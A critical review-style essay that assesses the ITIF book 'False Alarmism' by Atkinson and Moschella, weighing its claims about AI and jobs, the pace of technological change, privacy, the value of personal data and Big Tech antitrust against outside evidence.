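Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists ITIF criticized in 2024, has since found signs that AI is hurting young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), he and his coauthors Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers controlled for shocks that affected a whole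 company, but interest rates also rose in this period and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, so AI may not explain all of the fall.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found no significant change in earnings or hours. The two results are compatible because employers who need fewer people can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, which would barely change an average across existing workers.

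ITIF counts layoffs instead. Its *New Evidence Contradicts Myth That AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) reports that AI created about 119,900 jobs in 2024 and contributed to 12,700 layoffs, or 0.1 percent of all layoffs that year. This is good evidence that AI was not causing mass unemployment in 2024. But the layoff count leaves out jobs that employers never filled, a loss that would hurt young workers most. ITIF's figures also show AI creating more than nine jobs for every one it eliminated, while Atkinson and Wu found that technology had not created as many jobs as it eliminated in any decade. The most likely explanation is that companies were still building and installing AI, and that most of its effect on jobs was yet to come.

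People do sometimes blame AI too quickly. For example, unions claimed that General Motors had laid off more than 1,000 workers at an electric vehicle plant because it installed 50 robots. ITIF replied in July 2026 that weak demand for electric vehicles was a much more likely cause.

### Whether change is speeding up

Myth No. 11 in the book is that technological change is accelerating. The futurist Ray Kurzweil holds an extreme version of this view. According to Pew Research Center, he expects progress to keep accelerating until human and machine intelligence merge in about 2045. Atkinson considers the myth dangerous because he has heard members of Congress say that change is so fast that "we have to slow it down".

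Moschella, who wrote the chapter, measures the pace of change by how long a device takes to reach half of Americans. He told SiliconANGLE that electricity and the telephone took many years because someone had to wire the whole country. The telephone dates from 1876, and landlines took about a century to reach everyone who would ever have one, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Radio and television each reached half of Americans less than ten years after becoming commercially viable. That was much faster than the personal computer, a bit faster than the mobile phone and about as fast as the internet. Home robots, 3D printers, smart watches and smart thermostats had not reached half of Americans by 2024.

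This is decent evidence that Americans do not buy new devices any faster than their grandparents did, but it depends on when you start counting. Moschella counts television from when it became a viable product. He counts AI from the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers understood neural networks, and so says it took 60 years to arrive. *False Alarmism* dates the invention of television to 1927 and its rapid sales to the 1950s, so television was slow too if you count from its invention.

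ChatGPT reached 100 million users in a couple of months, but Moschella doesn't count that as evidence that change is speeding up. He calls ChatGPT an application, like a hit television show, rather than a platform that people have to buy and learn to use. Milton Berle's show could gain 50 million viewers in a year because they already owned televisions. This comparison explains why ChatGPT spread so fast, but new software still reaches people sooner than it used to, because billions of them already have the internet. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Generative AI therefore passed Moschella's own test faster than the personal computer did.

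He also divides the history of computing into eras of roughly a dozen years each: mainframes, minicomputers, personal computers, mobile phones, social media and now AI. The boundaries are loose, since by his own dates minicomputers lasted from the 1960s to the early 1980s and personal computers from the 1970s to the 1990s. He counts AI as an era here but leaves it out of his adoption chart because he considers it only an application.

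None of this measures how fast the technology itself improves. A phone can take as long as a television to reach half the population and still get better much more quickly. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is improving faster than it used to. They don't show that technology in general is accelerating, but people who make that claim usually have AI in mind.

Moschella is less consistent about impact. He told SiliconANGLE that the impact of technology isn't accelerating, since electricity, cars, planes and air conditioning changed life more than anything the computer industry has produced in its 60 years. A few minutes later he said that each wave of computing has had a bigger impact than the one before, and that AI's could be the biggest yet. Both claims can be true if computing started far behind electricity and has been catching up, but then he can't rule out that AI will have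 a bigger impact than electricity did.

ITIF's *Industry Disruption Isn’t Accelerating; It’s Shifting to the Physical World* (2023) plays down the impact of digital technology by pointing out that telephone companies, publishers and banks still exist. But a company's survival doesn't mean its workers kept their jobs. According to Atkinson and Wu, the number of telephone operators fell by 57 percent between 2000 and 2015.

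Productivity is a better measure of impact, and it gives Atkinson his strongest argument. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising quickly. He told Tews in July 2024 that American labour productivity had grown more slowly over "the last 15 or so years" than ever before. The economist Barry Eichengreen also wrote in Project Syndicate's *Two Myths About Automation* that total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, had stagnated since 2005 across the advanced economies.

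Atkinson exaggerated the record, however. The official series he and Wu used begins in 1947, so it can't show which period had the slowest growth in the country's history. Even within that series, productivity grew about as slowly between 1973 and 1990, at roughly 1.5 percent a year or a little less. A long average is also a poor way to tell whether AI has started to speed up productivity growth, because a recent improvement barely changes it. If 15 years of growth at 1.4 percent were followed by two at 3 percent, the average would rise only to about 1.6 percent.

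Atkinson wants productivity to grow much faster, and AI may make that happen. But when productivity last grew as fast as he would like, in the 1960s, occupational churn was more than twice as high as in the 2000s. If that happened again, many more people would have to change occupations, and ITIF's case would depend on how well they managed the change.

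## Privacy, data and Big Tech, and how the book was received

Technology can help most people and still seriously hurt some, in privacy as much as in employment. Moschella answers the charge that technology is destroying privacy by weighing the many who gain against the few who lose. He told SiliconANGLE that before the internet most people had "no privacy whatsoever". In a small town the pharmacist and the bookseller knew everybody's business, and someone with a question about sexuality or an embarrassing illness often had nowhere to ask it in confidence. Today they can type it into a search engine. They risk being harmed later by what Google's servers record, but Moschella thinks this almost never happens.

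He had listed ten gains of this kind in ITIF's *Technology Has Created Much More Privacy Than It Has Destroyed* (2022), the first draft of the chapter. For example, people can read about bankruptcy or divorce before they talk to a lawyer, and nobody on the subway can see the title of an e-book. Brookings' *Little discussed ways that technology enhances privacy* describes a related argument by Benjamin Wittes and Jodie Liu that some people most want privacy from governments and large companies, and others from people they know.

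These gains are real, and critics of the industry seldom count them. Moschella has much weaker support for his estimate of how far they outweigh the harm. He said that the people "actually hurt in any serious privacy way" number at most a tenth, and probably a hundredth, of those who benefit. This is his own judgement, and in 2022 he had admitted that the number of people harmed was "difficult to quantify". Even if he is right, the harm isn't small. If 300 million Americans benefit, his estimate implies that about 3 million, and perhaps as many as 30 million, have been seriously harmed.

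Counting people also ignores how much each of them gains or loses. Someone who avoids an awkward conversation with a pharmacist gains a little, while someone whose stalker buys their address from a data broker may lose a lot. If 100 people each gain one unit of well-being and one person loses 200, total well-being falls.

Moschella also compares the internet with a small town that has no internet. He should apply the same comparative test he applied to AI bias and compare the internet with a realistic alternative, such as the same internet with stricter privacy rules. A search engine could answer a question about an illness and delete the record the next day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* describes informational privacy as a right to control access to information about oneself. Online search gives people more control over what their neighbours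 learn about them but less over what companies learn. People could keep most of their privacy from neighbours without giving up that control to companies.

Moschella accepts some of this, and supports a national privacy standard, a right to opt out of data collection, and closer scrutiny of data brokers. He mainly objects to the tone of the debate, and has suggested that a congressional hearing should open by thanking technology companies for the privacy they have created. The law professor Daniel Solove would go further. In TeachPrivacy's *On Privacy and Technology*, he argues that individuals can't control their data, so the law should stop relying on them to do it. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar is closer to Atkinson and Moschella, and complains that privacy rules block large social benefits to prevent much smaller private harms.

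### Whether anonymous data stays anonymous

Atkinson told Tews that he worried about "locking up data" that AI needs, and he blamed the myth that datasets can "automatically and always" be re-identified. One dataset that can't be re-identified is enough to refute that claim. The more serious claim is that detailed records usually identify one person even without names.

Suppose a postal district has 10,000 residents, and a hospital publishes each patient's district, sex and date of birth. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations. If birthdays fall evenly, about 84 percent of residents have a unique combination, so anyone who knows a neighbour's date of birth can probably find that neighbour's record. If the hospital replaces date of birth with age by decade, there are only 16 combinations, with about 625 residents in each, and the neighbour is much harder to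 pick out.

In a 2019 *Nature Communications* study, Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye concluded that 15 demographic traits would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. Companies often release only a sample of their records, which seems to offer some protection because a match might be somebody else. To test this defence, the researchers built a statistical model that learns from an incomplete dataset how people's traits go together, then estimates the chance that a particular match is correct. They tried it on 210 populations. The study's abstract appears in ComplexDiscovery's *From De-Identification to Re-Identification*.

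An attacker would still have to know those 15 traits beforehand, so the study doesn't show that people are re-identified this often in practice. Security Debrief's *How useful is de-identification for protecting privacy?* supports Atkinson, arguing that re-identification remains fairly difficult when the data's owner uses proper techniques. It adds that the risk changes as attackers' methods improve and more personal information becomes available. Atkinson is therefore right to reject the claim that de-identified data can always be re-identified. But de-identification protects people largely by blurring or withholding details, often the ones that make the data useful for AI.

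### What a person's data is worth

Another myth the book disputes is that your data is gold. Moschella told Tews that if Google and Facebook divided half their profits among their roughly four billion users, each user would get about $4 a year from each company.

In 2023, Alphabet, Google's parent, earned $73.8 billion and Meta, which owns Facebook, earned $39.1 billion. The steps he described, taking half of the total and dividing it by four billion, give about $14 rather than $8. The result is $8 with some extra steps from ITIF's *Your Data Isn't Gold; It's Not Even Yours* (2022), where Moschella counted only 90 percent of Alphabet's profit as coming from advertising and gave part of the payout to websites, video makers and others who supply content.

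| Step | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Net income, 2023 | $73.8 billion | $39.1 billion |
| Profit from advertising | $66.4 billion (90%) | $39.1 billion (all) |
| Half given back | $33.2 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Users' share of that half | $16.6 billion (one half) | $14.7 billion (three quarters) |
| Per user, with four billion users | $4.15 | $3.67 |

However, profit is a strange measure of what data is worth. A bakery has to pay for flour even if it makes no profit. Google and Meta together earned about $370 billion from advertising in 2023, or about $92 per user. Atkinson told Tews in the same interview that ads are worth "almost nothing" without targeting. If so, most of that $92 depends on data. The $92 is still an upper limit rather than a fair price, because the data would earn little without the search engine, servers and engineers.

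One person's data adds almost nothing to the total, yet data is very valuable in bulk, which Moschella calls "a modern form of alchemy." A single user therefore can't bargain with Google, but users might do better as a group. For *Fighting back against the data leviathans*, Gull (2023) interviewed the economist Gregory Crawford and the philosopher Francis Cheneval, who want people to own their data and share in the profits. Moschella replies that the payments would be tiny, costly to administer and unfair, since advertisers pay most to reach the rich. He also argues that a company owns its records about its customers, just as a credit card issuer does. Atkinson dislikes the idea of paying with data, and mocked it by telling Tews's listeners that he is six foot seven and was now owed money for that data.

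Moschella is more convincing when he says that users get a bargain, since most would surely pay more than $8 a year for search, maps, email and video. But a water company without competitors could overcharge people even though they value water far more than the amount on their bill. Makridis and Thayer (2024), in *The Big Tech Antitrust Paradox*, make this kind of argument about "free" services. They contend that users give up personal data in exchange, and that courts looking for harm to consumers have let the companies gain too much market power.

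Moschella objects to calling data "the new oil" because many companies can use the same data at once, which is impossible with a barrel of oil. He also told SiliconANGLE that energy still matters more because people go to war over the physical world. This is a good reply to anyone who takes the slogan literally, but people who use it to mean that data gives companies power could accept both points.

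### Whether technology or the law ended earlier monopolies

According to the book, it is also a myth that Big Tech faces no competition and that antitrust cases have been essential. Moschella argues that new technology did more than the law to end the dominance of earlier companies. He relies on four cases from ITIF's *Theory Aside, Antitrust Advocates Should Keep Their 'Big Tech' Ambitions Narrow* (2022).

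The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969, seeking to separate its mainframes from its smaller systems, and dropped the case on 8 January 1982. By then the personal computer had arrived, and within a few years it had ended IBM's control of the industry. The same day, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone business, which became seven regional companies. Moschella thinks mobile phones, cable and the internet would have ended AT&T's monopoly anyway. He blames the breakup for the decline of Bell Labs, AT&T's research centre, and of AT&T's equipment maker, which now belongs to Nokia.

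In 1998 the department sued Microsoft to split Windows from its other software, just as the company was falling behind on the internet. Microsoft later missed the shift to mobile phones too. The fourth case began when the chipmaker AMD sued Intel in 1991 and ended with Intel paying $1.25 billion in 2009. Moschella grants that competition from AMD made computers cheaper, but he thinks it left Intel less able to keep up with Asian manufacturers.

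Supporters of antitrust, however, believe that the IBM case opened the way for Microsoft and that the Microsoft case saved Google, according to a hostile summary by the Information Economy Project (2020). Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, also credited the government with restraining earlier giants, according to theCUBE Research's 2022 interview with Moschella, *Governments Should Heed the History of Tech Antitrust Policy*.

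Some of Moschella's own evidence supports her. He approves of several remedies that governments forced on these companies. IBM had to let other firms' disk drives work with its computers and to price its software separately, which he says "really helped establish the software industry". AT&T had to let customers connect other companies' modems and let the long-distance carrier MCI use its network. Microsoft and Intel had to treat computer makers more fairly. Many people first reached the internet through a modem on a telephone line, so the internet, which weakened AT&T, depended partly on a rule AT&T had resisted. Moschella accepts such remedies but objects to the threat of a breakup, although that threat may be why some companies agreed to them.

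In both the 2022 essay and a 2024 op-ed for Legal Dive, he also says that Microsoft settled with minor concessions, but leaves out the important fact that a federal court had ruled against it in 2000 for illegally maintaining its monopoly. ABA Journal's *Google monopoly ruling shows 19th-century law can police Big Tech* mentions that ruling. New technology also took decades to end IBM's dominance of computing, which by his own account lasted through the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. The arrival of the personal computer did not compensate any customers who had overpaid in the meantime.

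Moschella's theory requires newcomers to grow into rivals, yet he defends the right of dominant companies to buy them. He asks whether Instagram's 13 employees should have turned down Facebook's $1 billion. They had good reason to accept it, but such purchases can keep newcomers from becoming rivals. IBM lost its lead to Microsoft and Intel partly because it had not bought them when they were small.

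Moschella's argument that today's giants can't all be monopolies is weaker still. "You can't have five monopolies," he told SiliconANGLE. "Mono means one." But a town's water and electricity companies can both be monopolies, because they sell different things. Moschella says IBM was a real monopoly, with about 70 percent of the computer business. In the government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that the company had about 90 percent of the American search market.

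### How the Google cases turned out

Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, distinguishes mainstream antitrust, which objects to what companies do to their competitors, from an "antimonopoly" movement that objects to how big companies are. Moschella is much closer to the mainstream, since he thinks regulators may fairly examine Apple's app store rules or Google's ad auctions. The search case was also about conduct. According to The Sling, Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly by paying phone makers, carriers and browsers to make it the default search engine.

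Three months later, Moschella wrote in Legal Dive that the case repeated an "embarrassing pattern" in which the government sues a company just as serious competition arrives, this time from OpenAI and others. The Biden administration had wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for default status and share data with rivals, according to Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025).

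In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. He let Google keep paying for placement but banned exclusive deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The new competition influenced him. Reason's *Google's Industry Dominance Isn't Unprecedented and It Isn't Forever* (2025) notes that he cited testimony from Apple's Eddy Cue that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years. Cue was not a neutral witness, because Google pays Apple for the default spot in Safari.

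This is roughly the kind of remedy Moschella recommends. It also fits a broader pattern. *Behavioral Antitrust*, an article in a University of Chicago law review, describes a long decline in judges' confidence in breakups. But it took a large antitrust case to get this remedy, so it is poor evidence that such cases are unnecessary. Google lost a second case in April 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it had illegally monopolized some of the technology that websites use to sell ads. The case against Meta gave Moschella's view more support. Judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's claims in November 2025, largely because Meta now competes with TikTok, which was Moschella's own example.

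Moschella is less welcoming of narrow remedies when Europe tries them. In 2022 he complained that new European Union rules imposed too many remedies at once, such as requiring Facebook to connect with other messaging services. That requirement resembles making AT&T connect to MCI, so his objection is mainly to the number and speed of the rules and their focus on American companies. Atkinson went further with Tews, attributing European regulation to "anti-Americanism, jealousy, and protectionism". He suggested, half-jokingly, that the US Treasury should collect Europe's fines and return them to the companies.

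### What the authors criticize

The authors also criticize the industry they defend. Moschella told SiliconANGLE that the industry had done a "pretty lousy job" on security, including ransomware, malware and identity. That weakens his argument about privacy, because data on Google's or Amazon's servers is only as safe as the companies' protection against thieves.

He used the same words about protecting children from harmful content. He suggested on The Bill Walton Show that software could estimate a user's age from their face. Atkinson added that the software should report only whether the person is over 18, without collecting a name. This could work, though adults would also have to show their faces to a camera.

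Moschella thinks the technology industry's biggest challenge is probably its dependence on China and Taiwan. He said companies had ridden the "China gravy train" since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and should have seen the danger coming.

In each case a company can make money while others bear much of the harm. Badly written software exposes hospitals to ransomware, and relying on one island for chips leaves the whole country vulnerable. Competition alone is unlikely to fix such problems, which makes them awkward for Atkinson's principle of waiting to see what the market can do.

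### Interviews, panels and the missing reviews

ITIF offered review copies when the book came out, but no journal, library magazine or newspaper appears to have published a full-length independent review. The response came mostly through podcasts and panels, many with sympathetic hosts. Tews told Atkinson and Moschella that she considered Europe's Digital Markets Act a step in the wrong direction. Walton urged his audience to buy the book and give money to ITIF, although he did say he feared censorship by Google.

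SiliconANGLE's interviewer asked harder questions. When Moschella denied that change was accelerating, the interviewer pointed out that new AI models were appearing daily. He also said that Nvidia had virtually no competition, but he shared Moschella's view of antitrust. SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it discusses are its sponsors or clients, and says these companies have no editorial control.

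Atkinson also appeared on TechFreedom's *Tech Facts and Fallacies*, a policy podcast hosted by Corbin Barthold. Their topics included content moderation, market concentration, whether technological progress hurts the middle class, and a challenge to privacy critics to "try living in an analogue village!" On 20 May 2024, the day ITIF posted the episode, Atkinson and Moschella took questions from Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment in a webinar for WITSA, an international technology industry alliance. ITIF's *Debunking Tech Myths About Privacy, Jobs, AI, and Today's Innovation Economy* (2024) calls the webinar a "lively fireside chat" about a "must-read" book.

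The Brussels think tank CEPS held a panel eight days later. Its announcement, *Who's afraid of Big Tech?*, described a discussion of anxieties "from AI to biotech" between Atkinson, the researcher Paul Timmers and Laura Nurski, who ran CEPS's programme on the future of work.

The clearest dissent came from Deb Donig, who hosts the podcast Technically Human. Introducing Atkinson and Moschella in *Agree to Disagree* (2024), she said she disagreed with them "both on the facts and the merits of the argument". Her introduction doesn't specify which facts she disputes. She invited them because she wants to talk with people she disagrees with, and she asked listeners to weigh their arguments against hers.

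### Whether the funding matters

Moschella argued against breaking up Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in an op-ed for Legal Dive, which told its readers that all three companies help fund ITIF. Atkinson has made a similar objection about the other side's funding, telling Walton that the Ford Foundation alone had supported more than a hundred "anti-technology" organizations.

Moschella's career doesn't fit very well with the simplest version of the objection, that the companies bought these opinions. SiliconANGLE's interviewer recalled that he said in a 1995 speech that Microsoft had peaked in power, and that people thought he was crazy. He told Tews that his 1997 book, *Waves of Power*, had already described how dominant computer companies get overthrown. Donors may have had little need to change his mind, since they could support a think tank that already agreed with them. Their money would then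 affect how widely his views spread more than what he believes.

Funding can also affect which mistakes go uncorrected. When Moschella described his calculation to Tews, he left out the steps that bring $14 down to $8. He also omitted the ruling against Microsoft from his history, and he put the harm to privacy at a hundredth of the benefit without any count. All three mistakes favour the companies. Someone who simply admires technology could make them too, so they don't prove that money was the cause. But a reviewer with no stake in the industry would have been more likely to catch them.
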